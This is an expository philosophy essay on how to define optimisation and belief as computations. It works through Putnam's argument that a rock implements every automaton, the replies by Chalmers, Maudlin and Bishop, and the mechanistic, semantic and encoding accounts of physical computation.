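# Optimisation, belief and the problem of saying which computations a physical system performs

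## What it would take to define optimisation and belief as computations

To optimise is to bring about outcomes that score well by some measure, and to believe something is to take the world to be a certain way. People say that a navigation program believes a road is open, or that a trading program optimises for profit, and they usually mean this as a fact about what the machine computes. Neither word has an accepted definition in terms of computation. Dovetail, a research group that studies the mathematics of agents, concedes in *Defining optimization* that no formal definition of an optimising system is generally accepted, and that people tend to feel they know one when they see it. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, find a similar lack of common theory in research on belief in large language models, the text-predicting networks behind chatbots.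 An older problem about computation itself underlies both. Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, asks why people describe laptops as computing but seldom stomachs, hurricanes or rocks, and calls the question notoriously hard. Some philosophers speak of a foundational crisis, though Shagrir is not sure the problem is that serious.

Researchers who treat AI systems as agents, meaning systems that pursue goals, need to know which computations a system performs because their predictions depend on it. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the example of a delivery drone. The same machine can carry a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal, and a drone with a harmless goal is still dangerous if its map marks a highway as the delivery address. Correcting the map would not help if the drone had the wrong goal, so making it safe requires telling the two faults apart. Kenton,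 Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, add that modellers often assume which part of a system is the agent, and that a wrong assumption undermines the safety analysis based on it. Levine accepts that the goals of a calculator or a compiler belong only to its human operator, but wants definitions precise enough to measure the goals and beliefs of AI agents and to determine when a system has neither.

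### States, automata and mappings

A system's physical state is everything about it at one moment that affects what it does next. For a pendulum, this is its angle and speed; for a thermostat, it includes the bend of a metal strip and the position of a switch. The state changes according to the laws of physics, usually through a continuum of intermediate values.

A finite-state automaton is much simpler. It is an abstract machine with finitely many states and a table that lists the next state for each combination of current state and input. The table may also list an output for each combination. One of the smallest automata has two states, 0 and 1, takes no outside input and switches at every step, so it runs 0, 1, 0, 1.

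An automaton is abstract, so claiming that a physical object runs one requires a mapping, a rule that assigns each physical state of the object to a state of the automaton. The object has far more states than the automaton, so the mapping normally involves coarse-graining, which means treating many detailed physical states as one. An engineer does this when treating every voltage near zero as a 0. Philosophers say that an object implements a computation when it really carries it out, but they disagree about what that requires. The least demanding account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* comes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam in the 1960s. On his account, an object implements a computation whenever there is some mapping under which the transitions between its physical states match the transitions between the computation's states.

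This definition is too permissive. The encyclopedia's example is a rock in the morning sun, which warms from temperature T to T+1, then T+2, then T+3. If we map T and T+2 to the state 0, and T+1 and T+3 to the state 1, the rock has run the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1. Nothing about the rock makes these groupings natural; whoever wrote the mapping chose them to produce that sequence. Putnam himself later argued that if mappings are this unrestricted, any sufficiently complex object performs every computation in a broad class.

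### Belief as a causal role

The problem with rocks extends to belief through functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by their causal role rather than by what they are made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) uses the example of pain, defined roughly as the state that injury tends to cause and that tends to cause wincing and a desire to be rid of it. On this view, a silicon creature would be in pain if it had a state with those causes and effects.

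Putnam's early version of functionalism identified mental states with the states in an automaton's table. Believing that it will rain might then be the state in which a person who looks at the weather report takes an umbrella, if that person also wants to stay dry. Someone who likes getting wet can hold the same belief and leave the umbrella at home. Because behaviour depends on both beliefs and desires, most attempts define the two together. Later functionalists mostly gave up Putnam's identification, since a table state is the state of the whole machine at once and a person holds many beliefs at the same time. They define mental states jointly, by how those states interact with one another, with the senses and with behaviour. But they too need a rule for saying when a physical system has states in the right roles, and rocks would have beliefs under a rule as lax as the one by which the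 rock counted as computing.

Decision theory puts numbers on belief and desire. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. A utility is a number that scores an outcome by how much the agent wants it. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities it might lead to, each weighted by its probability. Kenton and colleagues use a mouse on three squares in a row, which starts in the middle and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side with probability 0.25. Suppose its credence that the cheese is on the right is 0.9, and that cheese is worth 1 and no cheese 0. Then:

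- going right has expected utility 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
- going left has expected utility 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

So a mouse that maximises expected utility chooses right. If its credence were 0.1 instead, the two expected utilities would swap and it would choose left. If the mouse keeps its credence of 0.9 but the cheese is actually on the left, it still chooses right, and finds the cheese only when it slips, one time in four. Its choice was still the best available given what it believed. The arithmetic fits the mouse's behaviour equally well whether or not the mouse does any such sums in its head.

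### Optimisation as a problem and as a process

In mathematics, an optimisation problem consists of a set of options and an objective, a function that gives each option a score. A solution is an option that no other option outscores. Suppose a room is at 17 °C, each ten minutes of heating adds one degree, and the room loses no heat. The options are the numbers of minutes of heating from 0 to 60, and the objective gives a higher score the closer the room is to 20 °C at the end of the hour. The solution is 30 minutes, whether or not any heater exists.

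Optimisation in the world is a process that pushes events towards outcomes that score well. A thing can be the solution to a problem without any such process. Kenton and colleagues describe a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. It may be the best possible rock for reducing the flow of water, but it got there by accident, and it would be no different if the pipe were wider. A program can also work out a solution without acting on it, as when it prints "30 minutes" with no heater attached. Alex Flint's proposed definition of optimisation is based on where a whole system ends up, whatever goes on inside it, while others require a component that compares options.

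### The thermostat

A wall thermostat set to 20 °C turns the heating on below 19 °C and off above 21 °C. As an automaton, it has two states and three kinds of input.

| State now | Below 19 °C | 19 to 21 °C | Above 21 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heating on | stays on | stays on | goes off |
| Heating off | goes on | stays off | stays off |

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist McCarthy (1979) claimed, partly to provoke, that a thermostat can believe a room is cold. McCarthy gave it three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. McCarthy admitted that nobody needs these beliefs to understand a thermostat, but they can be useful. When the upstairs of McCarthy's own house grew too hot, it made sense to ask whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed the rooms were cold, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly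 believed the water was. Neither had made a mistake; a controller could not shut off the hot water because a valve was stuck.

McCarthy ascribes to his thermostat no belief about whether the heat is on. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, granted it about half a dozen beliefs for the sake of argument, including that the boiler is on or off. It is not obvious what could resolve even this seemingly trivial disagreement. McCarthy's three beliefs come from sorting the temperature readings into three ranges, while the two states in the table come from the heating switch. Both are fair descriptions of the same equipment, but they yield different lists of beliefs.

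One relevant fact about the wiring is whether anything in the box varies with the temperature of the room. Something still does if the wires to the furnace are cut, and McCarthy would still say that the thermostat knows the room is cold, since saying so may help the person who has to fix it. Another is what else the box could control. Dennett points out that the same mechanism, attached to different equipment, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing inside it is about heat in particular. The more ways it has of sensing the room and acting on it, the fewer other jobs it could do.

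It also matters whether belief and goal have separate places in the mechanism. In a common type of mechanical thermostat, the dial turns the mount that holds the metal strip, so the switch responds only to the difference between the reading and the setting. Turning the dial up two degrees therefore affects the switch in the same way as cooling the room by two degrees. From the switch onward, believing the room is colder and wanting it warmer are physically the same. A digital thermostat that stores the two numbers separately is a better candidate for having both a belief and a goal.

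*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* argues that an animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many kinds of sensation, and that probably no single chemical explanation covers exactly those behaviours. Describing what the animal wants and thinks lets us group them. By that standard, the case for attributing wants and thoughts to the thermostat is weak, because one bending strip explains every switch it makes.

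It is no easier to settle whether the thermostat optimises the temperature. It keeps the room within a narrow band when someone opens a window, which is optimisation of a sort. But it never compares two actions and cannot predict the result of either. If its output were wired to an air conditioner, as Levine proposes, it would respond to a cold room by making it colder. Kenton and colleagues conclude from a similar case that a thermostat on its own is not an agent, because it does not adapt when its actions start to have different effects. They would count the thermostat together with its designers as an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known its actions would have those effects. Someone could establish all of this by inspecting the thermostat and still not know whether it believes or optimises anything, because people have not agreed which of these facts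 count.

### Four demands on a definition

A definition of belief or optimisation that could settle such cases has to do four things.

1. It excludes rocks. If an ordinary rock believes things and optimises things, then learning that a computer does so is no news.
2. It includes clear cases. A person who thinks there is milk in the fridge has a belief, and a chess program searching for its best move is optimising. A definition strict enough to rule these out has changed the subject.
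3. It allows error. Some beliefs are false, and some attempts at optimisation fail.
4. It does not hang on an observer's free choice of description. Two people who know all the physical facts should reach the same verdict, even if one prefers to group the states differently or to draw the edge of the system somewhere else.

The demand for error applies to beliefs, computations and goals. *Are language models rational?* (2024) treats truth as the standard of correctness specific to belief: a false belief is defective, and not every internal representation is subject to that standard. If a computer programmed to calculate one function malfunctions and gives the wrong output, then on an account that considers only the causal process, it correctly computed some other function, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Similarly, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) note in *Agency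 Is Frame-Dependent* that a broken thermostat, stuck at 20 °C, can be described as having the goal of setting the room to 20 °C. If a definition fits the goal to whatever the system did, the system can never fail. Failure requires a standard other than the behaviour itself, and for a thermostat the obvious source is what the designer or the owner wanted. Relying on that source makes the fourth demand harder to meet, because it brings an observer back in.

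Some philosophers reject the fourth demand. John Searle held that which computation a system performs depends on how people interpret it. Abel and colleagues, who work on machine learning, take a similar view of agency. They argue that to say whether a system is an agent, someone must first choose its boundary, the variables to consider, what counts as a meaningful goal and what counts as adapting, and that these choices are arbitrary. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, hold that the observer supplies both a regulating system's goal and the beliefs that go with it, but that the patterns in the system's behaviour that make this interpretation possible are real.

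Dennett takes a middle position. His intentional stance is the strategy of predicting a system by treating it as a rational believer. People are free to adopt the stance or not, but Dennett argues that how well it predicts is an objective fact. He applies it even to the lectern he was speaking from. We could predict that the lectern will stay put by saying that it believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there, but this predicts nothing new, because everyone already knew the lectern would stay put. Dennett also allows that two rival sets of beliefs might predict the same person about equally well, and that there may then be no fact about which of them the person holds.

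## Putnam's proof that a rock runs every automaton, and the replies

In an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, Hilary Putnam set out to prove that every ordinary open system, meaning any object that its surroundings can affect, runs every finite-state automaton. His theorem would mean that the rock warming in the sun runs all of these automata, not just one short sequence. Many people in AI and cognitive science think that running the right automaton is enough for having a mind. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, points out that if they and Putnam are both right, a rock has a mind. Putnam concluded that computational functionalism, which he had once defended, cannot be the foundation for a theory of mind.

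### Seven one-minute intervals

Putnam considers a rock between 12:00 and 12:07, and calls its complete physical state at an instant its maximal state. He argues that the rock is never in the same maximal state twice, because light and gravity from natural clocks keep changing it slightly. Chalmers suspects that these influences could sometimes cancel out, but he accepts the premise because a theorem about every object that never repeats a maximal state would still be striking.

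Putnam then divides the seven minutes into one-minute intervals. The state s1 is the set of all maximal states that the rock passes through from 12:00 until just before 12:01, s2 is the set for the next minute, and so on up to s7. No maximal state recurs, so these sets cannot overlap, and the rock is in exactly one of them at any time. The automaton in Putnam's example alternates between two states, A and B, and has to run ABABABA over seven steps. He defines a physical state a as "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7" and a physical state b as "s2 or s4 or s6", and maps a to A and b to B.

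| Minute starting | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of the rock | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | s5 | s6 | s7 |
| Grouped state | a | b | a | b | a | b | a |
| State of the automaton | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |

The same method works for any automaton that takes no input. If, in the automaton's table, A leads to B, B to C and C back to A, we group s1 with s4 and s7, s2 with s5, and s3 with s6. We can get longer runs by using shorter intervals.

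The state a is a fixed set of physical conditions, and Putnam used the time only to pick them out, so its meaning does not change from minute to minute. A better objection is that grouping these conditions into one state is unnatural. Chalmers doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states that would support this objection. Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, points out that ordinary electronics relies on similar groupings, since one computational state of a PC can correspond to signals in different components and places. Some philosophers try to restrict the mapping by conditions that have nothing to do with causation, but Chalmers does not take this approach.

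John Searle reached a conclusion like Putnam's with a much less technical argument. In *The Rediscovery of Mind* (1992) he wrote that the wall behind him was running Wordstar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern of molecular movement in the wall has the same structure as the program. A typical wall contains more than 10^25 atoms, according to Sprevak, so there are many patterns to choose from, but Searle did not identify the one he had in mind. As Scheutz explains in *Do Walls Compute After All?*, the philosopher Jack Copeland showed how to construct one. We record the contents of a real computer's registers, its small internal stores, while it runs Wordstar, and then label successive states of the wall with what we recorded. Copeland objected that all the computing took place outside the wall, and that the labels were assigned afterwards and covered only that period.

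Bishop, in *Dancing with Pixies*, defends mappings made after the fact by arguing that nobody can read the value of a computer's variable off a voltage either, without first knowing that, say, 5 volts stands for TRUE. That is true, but the convention about 5 volts also covers runs that haven't happened yet, unlike the labels on the wall, which cover only the run that somebody recorded.

### What the rock would have done

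Chalmers's reply centres on this difference. Putnam's mapping shows that each time the rock was in state a, it went on to state b. To implement the automaton, the rock must meet the counterfactual condition that if it were in a, however it got there, it would go on to b. Chalmers argues that the rock fails this condition both for the transitions it made and for those it never made.

The rock's transitions were unreliable. If one extra photon had hit the rock at noon, or the Sun had been a centimetre further away, to use Sprevak's examples, the rock might have drifted into physical states that appear nowhere in s1 to s7. Putnam tried to show that being in state a causes the rock to enter state b. He argued that a mathematically omniscient being could work out the rock's whole future from its present state, the laws of nature and the conditions at its boundary. But those boundary conditions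 include everything that will reach the rock during the following minute. Chalmers calls this information illegitimate because the state in one interval has to settle the next state without it.

Suppose the automaton's table also includes transitions that never came up in the run, from C to D and from D to E. The rock was never in a state that maps to C, so this part of the table corresponds to nothing in the rock. Putnam matched a trace, the sequence of states in a single run, and many different automata can produce the same trace. Chalmers therefore amends the definition of implementation to require that the mapping cover every state of the automaton and that every line of the table hold counterfactually.

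In his book, Putnam had dismissed counterfactuals of the form "if the rock had not been in a, it would not have gone on to b". Philosophers usually assess such claims by asking what happens in the possible worlds most similar to ours, and he thought similarity between worlds was too vague to rely on. Chalmers replies that his condition needs no such comparison. It covers all, or nearly all, situations in which the system is in a, just as the law of gravity covers all pairs of masses. An attraction that held between two masses only from 12:00 to 12:07 today, because of unusual surroundings, would not be a law.

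### A clock and a dial

Sprevak recalls that many philosophers took the counterfactual condition to be a decisive answer, and that Chalmers at first presented it as sufficient. In the 1996 paper Chalmers shows that it is not, because Putnam's result still holds if the object has two simple parts, a clock and a dial. The clock goes through a sequence of different states whatever happens around it. The dial has many settings and stays where someone puts it. Most objects have something that can serve as each, and strapping a wristwatch to the rock would supply a clock.

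Consider an automaton in which A leads to B, B to A, C to D, and D to A. We label each combination of clock reading and dial setting as follows.

| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B |
| Dial at 2 | C | D | A | B |

On the actual run the dial stays at 1 and the system goes through A, B, A, B. If someone had set the dial to 2 at the start, it would have gone through C, D, A, B. The clock moves the system one column to the right at each step, and we chose the labels so that the next cell always has the state that the automaton's table specifies. We count the system as being in A whenever it is in a cell labelled A, and likewise for the other three states. If the grid still lacks some of the automaton's states, we use more dial settings. The last column has no successor, so Chalmers lets the clock have infinitely many states.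 He thinks most continuous systems satisfy this assumption.

So every system with a clock and a dial runs every automaton without input, counterfactuals included. Chalmers accepts this and attributes it to how little structure these automata have. Their states form chains that never branch and that end in loops, which a clock and a dial can match. A person, by contrast, would have acted differently if events had gone differently. A videotape of the person's life passes through the same sequence without that flexibility. One possible objection is that a blind, deaf and paralysed person has a mind but no working inputs. Chalmers answers that we can draw the boundary further in and count stimulation of the optic nerve or the visual cortex as the input, because the person's cortex would still respond if stimulated.

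### Inputs and a tape recorder

Putnam's claim about rocks covers only automata without inputs and outputs, since a rock has nothing suitable to serve as either. For automata that have them, he claimed only that any system with the right input-output behaviour runs every automaton with that behaviour. Even this, if true, would be bad for functionalists, who think that what goes on inside a system matters. Their theory would reduce to behaviourism, on which having a mind is just being disposed to behave in certain ways.

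Much depends on what counts as an input. Sprevak notes that if any physical change counts, we can repeat Putnam's trick on a thin layer at the object's surface. Scheutz does something similar with a wall. He treats the changing conditions at its boundary as its input, labels each with the next character in the input string, and labels the inside to match. Because the labels exist only for one particular string, Scheutz suggests that the counterfactual condition holds vacuously. That doesn't seem to follow, since the condition concerns what the same wall would have done with a different string. Scheutz also wonders whether anyone can demand counterfactuals at all, given that an ordinary PC stops working in a strong magnetic field. But Chalmers allows us to set extraordinary surroundings aside.

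We could instead require inputs to be of a definite physical kind, such as key presses for a word processor. This rules out the wall, but doesn't constrain what happens between input and output. Chalmers compares two automata. One outputs 0 whatever number it receives. The other searches exhaustively for factors of the number, outputting 0 at every step, and then outputs 0 whether or not the number is prime. The two are indistinguishable from outside, yet nobody would expect a device built to implement the first to be testing for primes.

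Adding a clock and a dial to the zero device is not enough to turn it into a prime tester. The clock would tick in the same way for every input, while the tester's next state depends on the input. Regrouping states can't always fix this, because two different input histories may leave the device in the same physical state when they should leave the tester in different states. So Chalmers adds an input memory, a part that enters a different state for every possible sequence of inputs, as a tape recorder does.

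Suppose the device receives the number 91 and then a series of blanks. Its recorder holds first "91", then "91, blank", then "91, blank, blank". We label these as the tester's successive steps in looking for a factor, up to the step at which it finds that 7 divides 91. We do the same for every other sequence of inputs. Each history has its own physical state, so the labels never conflict, and the device would move to the correctly labelled state whatever it received next. The dial covers any states of the tester that no input reaches from its starting state. By the amended definition, a device that outputs 0 and keeps a record of its inputs is testing numbers for primality. Whoever writes the mapping has to divide 91 by 7, because the device never does. Chalmers finds the result "quite counterintuitive" but sees no way to avoid it if we stay with finite-state automata. It also means that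 any two people who would behave alike run the same automata, provided each carries a dial and a video camera.

The same problem arises without a recorder. A standard theorem holds that any two automata with the same input-output behaviour implement a common, simpler automaton with that behaviour. If a system's mental properties depend only on the simplest automaton that produces its behaviour, then systems that behave alike have the same mental properties. Chalmers concludes that a functionalist who wants to avoid behaviourism must accept that extra structure sometimes matters, or give up finite-state automata as the basis of the mind.

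### Automata with parts

Chalmers replaces the finite-state automaton, in which each state is a single label with no internal structure, with the combinatorial state automaton, whose state is a list of entries [S1, S2, ..., Sn]. Each entry can take finitely many values, and a rule for each entry gives its next value as a function of the whole current list and the input. The squares of a Turing machine's tape are an example of such entries. To implement a combinatorial state automaton, a physical system must have a separate region for each entry, with a mapping from the region's states to the entry's values. The system would also have to follow the rules from any combination of values, including combinations that never occur.

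These automata can compute nothing that finite-state automata cannot, at least when the lists are finite, but they require more of a physical object. For example, one such automaton has two entries, each 0 or 1, which swap values at every step, so that [0, 1] becomes [1, 0] and [0, 0] stays as it is. Two rocks that do not affect each other, each with its own clock and dial, cannot implement this automaton with one rock for each entry. The left rock's next state depends only on its own current state, whatever the right rock is doing. But the automaton requires the left entry to become 0 if the right entry was 0, and 1 if it was 1, and one physical state cannot map to both values. If we instead describe the same automaton as having four states without parts, a single rock with a clock and a dial can run it.

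Giving each region its own input memory does not help, for the same reason. The trick works only if every region is sensitive to the previous state of every other region. In Chalmers's example, three components hold the strings a, b and c, the system receives an input I, and each component then stores the whole of abcI. Every combination now leads to states that have only one possible history, so we can label them as we like. But each string becomes about three times as long at every step, and after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10^47 times its original length. If a component starts with one symbol and uses one atom per symbol, by step 53 it needs more than 10^25 atoms, about as many as a wall contains.

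If an automaton has n components, the false implementation grows by a factor of n at each step. An automaton detailed enough to describe a mind would have far more than three components, so its false implementation would become larger than the universe within a fraction of a second of the brain's activity. Chalmers concludes that no practically possible system runs a complex automaton in this way, and that Searle's wall almost certainly lacks the causal organisation to run Wordstar.

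An object can still run more than one automaton. Everything runs the trivial one-state automaton, and a computer can run several programs at once. An observer may choose which of these descriptions to use, but on this account the choice does not affect whether a description is true. This mostly meets the demand that two people who know all the physical facts should agree. Chalmers suggests attributing mental properties to a system together with a particular automaton, since one machine running two suitable programs might have two minds.

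### Two gaps in the definition

Chalmers himself names two gaps. The ever-growing system could not exist in our universe, but it satisfies the definition, and he thinks it should not. He would rather add a clause to the definition than accept that anything so large contains every computation, as Borges's imaginary library contains every book. The clause might require a uniform mechanism behind the transitions rather than a patchwork, or require each state to be causally relevant to what the system does. He does not work out either idea, and the second is awkward because the prime tester does real calculations that make no difference to its output, which is always 0.

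The other gap is that the rule requiring each entry to have its own physical region looks too strict. A computer with virtual memory moves a stored value to wherever there is free space and keeps a pointer to its current location. Yet without some such rule, the repair fails. We could say that the left entry of a single rock running the four-state version of the swapping automaton is 0 whenever the rock's state maps to [0, 0] or [0, 1], and that its right entry is 0 whenever the state maps to [0, 0] or [1, 0]. The undivided rock would then count as having two parts that swap values. Chalmers leaves open how far anyone can loosen the rule without letting such cases in. The question is also practical, because a 2025 theorem about neural networks gives a similar result when nothing restricts the translation from activations to an algorithm's variables.

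Other philosophers think the account has more serious problems. Brown (2012), in *Combinatorial-state automata and models of computation*, suggests that finite combinatorial automata without input have trivial implementations much like those Chalmers introduced them to avoid. If so, Chalmers loses one of his answers about the paralysed person, which was to describe the brain as an automaton with many parts and no inputs. Sprevak also argues that the account does not block the triviality arguments and is less general than Chalmers supposes. A Turing machine keeps its data on the tape, separate from the control states that operate on the data. Rewriting the machine as a single list of entries loses that distinction, so the list may not capture how the machine computes.

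### Machinery that never moves

Every version of the repair relies on counterfactuals about what a system would have done in other circumstances. Tim Maudlin had attacked that reliance in *Computation and Consciousness* (1989), seven years before Chalmers's paper. He assumes that a person's experience at a given time depends only on the physical activity at that time. He then designs a machine whose activity is as simple as possible while the counterfactuals remain true.

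Suppose that running a certain program on a certain tape is enough to produce a toothache. A clockwork machine called Klara runs the program on a tape made from a row of water troughs, full for 1 and empty for 0. Maudlin rearranges the troughs in the order in which this run visits them. If the run returns to a trough, he puts a second trough at the later place and joins the two with a pipe. A much simpler machine called Olympia, an arm that travels from left to right filling some troughs and emptying others, can now make the same changes to the tape. The arm moves in the same way whatever the troughs contain, so by itself it runs no interesting program.

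Maudlin then restores the missing counterfactuals. Each trough gets a float, which is chained to a spare copy of Klara. A block of wood holds each copy at the stage the program should have reached when the arm gets to that trough. If a trough contains something unexpected, its float moves, the chain pulls out the block, the copy takes over and the arm stops. Olympia would now respond correctly to any tape, so it satisfies the counterfactual condition. On the expected tape, though, no float moves and the copies stand still.

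If we hang a thin piece of metal between the gear teeth of every copy, touching nothing, the gears would jam if a block ever came out. The counterfactuals are then false, and Olympia no longer runs the program. On the computational theory the toothache should be gone, although the arm, the water and the floats do exactly what they did before. Likewise, if the chains gradually rusted, the toothache should end when they became too weak to pull out the blocks. Maudlin uses a pinball machine to answer the objection that different counterfactuals simply are different physical activity. If we remove some pins that the ball never touches, it follows the same path for the same reasons, even though we have changed where it would have gone had we launched it differently.

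Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, makes a similar argument against Chalmers. He borrows a machine from Alan Turing, a wheel that clicks through three positions, one each second, unless someone applies a brake. Its table branches because the next position depends on the brake. But once we know that the brake stays off, only the sequence 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3 remains, and Putnam's method can match that sequence to states of a rock. The same holds for a robot whose input we know in advance. Bishop needs the rock to match only one trace of the robot's program, not to run the whole program, so no component has to grow.

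The obvious objection is that the robot, unlike the rock, has experiences because it would have responded to other inputs. Bishop answers by imagining a robot that looks at a red square and experiences bright red. We delete the branches of its program that it does not take, one at a time, until only a fixed sequence is left. If the experience disappears along the way, it disappears because we removed instructions that the robot was never going to carry out. Chalmers objected in discussion that the final robot is insensitive to its input and acts like a clockwork toy. Bishop replies that a fault could jam the original robot's image memory on a red square. That robot would also be insensitive to what was in front of it, but it would run the same program on the same data, so its experience should not change. This reply is weaker than the deletion argument, because the jammed robot still has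 all its branches and would respond if the memory held another picture. Chalmers says the same about the paralysed person's cortex.

Klein (2019) connects Maudlin's argument with those about rocks and walls. A rock runs every automaton unless we add the counterfactual condition, but then whether Olympia is computing depends on strips of metal that touch nothing. *The Causal History of Computational Activity* (1991) would avoid this dependence by also requiring the input to be an active cause of what the machine does. The water in Olympia's troughs does not make the arm do anything on the expected run, so Olympia is not computing with or without the metal, and the toothache never depended on the metal. Hardcastle, in *Conscious Computations*, also defends the computational theory, arguing that Maudlin confuses an algorithm for computing a function with the actual computations. Requiring an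 active cause seems the best reply to Olympia, though it means accepting that true counterfactuals are not sufficient for computing. It is less clear how this requirement applies to Bishop's robot, which loses its branches one at a time.

Both critics admit that their case is strongest for consciousness. A toothache happens at a particular time, but intelligence and understanding, Maudlin says, seem to be much more a matter of dispositions. Bishop allows that whether a machine recognises the strings of a simple language may depend on what it would have done with other strings. He denies only that experience depends on what the machine would have done. Belief looks more like recognition than like a toothache, at least for a functionalist. The person with the umbrella still believes it will rain even if they stay at home all day, because of what they would do if they went out.

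Maudlin does not think that this fully rescues the computational view. He objects that Olympia would solve a problem intelligently with the metal out of the way but stupidly with it in place, even though the movements and the solution would be the same. That sounds odd as a description of a single answer, but much less odd to anyone who has to predict the machine. A working smoke alarm and one with a flat battery are equally silent on a night without a fire, but people test the battery because only the working alarm would sound in a fire. Similarly, the metal in Olympia's gears has no effect on the run with the expected tape, but it makes the machine jam if one trough is changed.

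## Further conditions proposed to rule out arbitrary mappings

Chalmers restricts mappings by considering what a system would have done in other circumstances and whether it has enough separate parts. Others have proposed restrictions based on what the parts are for, what the states represent, who uses the system, or how much effort it takes to apply the mapping. Most of these exclude the rock that warms in the morning sun, but they have different implications for brains, broken calculators and even a single electronic gate.

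### States that give nothing extra away

The robust mapping account, which Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini published in 2024, stays closest to Chalmers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in an entry that Piccinini co-wrote, lists its three conditions:

1. The system has parts whose physical states map onto every value of every variable in the computation.
2. When one physical state leads to another, the matching computational states follow each other in the same way.
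3. Each physical state tells us exactly as much about the course of the computation as the computational state it maps to.

The rock fails the third condition. Its temperatures T and T+2 both map to 0. If we know only that the automaton is in state 0, we cannot tell whether this is the first 0 or the second, but we could find out with a thermometer. Chalmers's clock and dial seem to fail in the same way, because the clock reading shows how far the run has got. A circuit that switches between two voltages meets the condition, since it returns to the same voltage each time.

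Read strictly, though, the third condition would exclude the circuit too. Circuits warm up as they run, so a full physical description would also distinguish the first 0 from the second. If Putnam was right that no ordinary object is ever in the same maximal state twice, the condition would exclude every computer. So someone has to select the quantity it applies to, such as voltage. Even then, the rock probably wouldn't count as performing any complicated computation. Some atom in the rock may well vibrate from side to side and so run 0, 1, 0, 1 robustly, but it isn't a serious problem if rocks run an automaton that simple.

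### Functions

Piccinini's earlier mechanistic account defines a computer as a mechanism whose parts have functions, as the parts of a heart do, and whose own function is to compute. Computing means processing something, such as a string of digits, by a rule that depends only on certain differences between portions of it. The digits could be voltages, gear positions or holes in a card, so long as the mechanism responds differently to different digits.

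On this account, a rock computes nothing because its parts have no functions. A stomach's parts do have functions, but it doesn't compute either, because digestion depends on the chemistry of the food. This would answer Shagrir's question of why people don't say that stomachs compute. The account also allows for error. A calculator that prints 5 for 2 + 2 has failed to add, because adding is its function.

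In *Computation in Physical Systems: a Normative Mapping Account*, Schweizer (2019) doubts that such functions are objective. Suppose a device gives the right sum for 50,000 pairs of numbers and then, because of a hidden fault, gives wrong answers for larger ones. We could say that it was adding badly or that it was correctly computing a different function. Its parts obeyed the laws of physics throughout, so nothing at the physical level counts as a mistake. Piccinini can reply that the manufacturer built it to add, but then the standard of correctness comes from the manufacturer's intentions.

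For brains, defenders of the mechanistic account usually appeal to natural selection, and say that a trait's function is whatever its ancestors did that helped them survive and spread. Schweizer thinks people only project purposes onto this process. Bishop and Nasuto (2026) make a better objection in *From Maps to Metabolism*. They accept that evolutionary history narrows the range of suitable descriptions, but argue that selection favours physical mechanisms and does not settle how to divide their states into symbols. Suppose some neurons have the function of making an animal flee from predators. If the animal sees a predator and stays put, we can say the neurons have malfunctioned, but we still don't know which of their firing rates count as a 1.

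### Representational content

According to the semantic account, only states that represent something can take part in a computation. The philosopher Jerry Fodor's slogan for this was "no computation without representation", and Shagrir defends a version of the view. On this account, the rock does not compute if its temperatures represent nothing, however neatly someone groups them.

How much the semantic account rules out depends on its theory of representation. On some theories, a state represents whatever it reliably varies with. The rock's temperature varies with the sunshine, so it would represent the sunshine, and the rock might compute after all. If instead a state represents whatever an observer takes it to represent, Searle's wall could again count as running his word processor.

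A common objection is that computability theory, a branch of mathematics, defines computation without reference to representation. A program that sorts meaningless strings of letters performs a computation, just as one that sorts names does. Some versions of the account also imply that two physically identical systems can perform different computations, because their states represent different things if one lives among water and the other among a different liquid that looks and tastes the same. Frances Egan avoids this by requiring only mathematical content, such as numbers, which physical duplicates share.

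Anyone who hopes to define belief in terms of computation faces a further problem. A belief is a representation, so if we must know what a system represents before we can say what it computes, the definition is circular. We could try to explain some simpler kind of representation through causal links with the world, and then build beliefs out of that, but much of the explanation would then come from those links rather than from computation.

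### Someone to encode and decode

In *When does a physical system compute?*, Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2013) compare computing with physics. A physicist uses mathematics to predict what an object will do, whereas a computer user runs a physical object to find the result of a calculation. To add 1 and 2, for instance, the user encodes 01 and 10 as voltages in two registers, the circuits change the voltages, and the user decodes the final voltages as 11.

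Horsman and colleagues list four requirements for using a physical system to compute. The user needs a well-tested theory of the device, a way to encode inputs and decode outputs, and at least one basic physical operation that takes inputs to outputs. The decoded result must also match what the mathematics gives, and the theory must be good enough to make us confident that it will match for untried inputs. A rock doesn't meet these requirements because nobody gives it a problem or reads an answer from it. Labelling its states afterwards doesn't meet them either, because the labels don't help anyone predict a result.

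On Horsman and colleagues' account, every computation needs a computational entity, something that does the encoding and decoding. They deny that this makes computation subjective. If a student is using a calculator, an onlooker can test the hypothesis that the student is putting in problems and reading out answers. If a cat walks across a keyboard and happens to type a program for solving a differential equation, the hypothesis that the cat is solving one is a bad one. The entity need not be conscious or even alive, and could be a computer that uses another computer.

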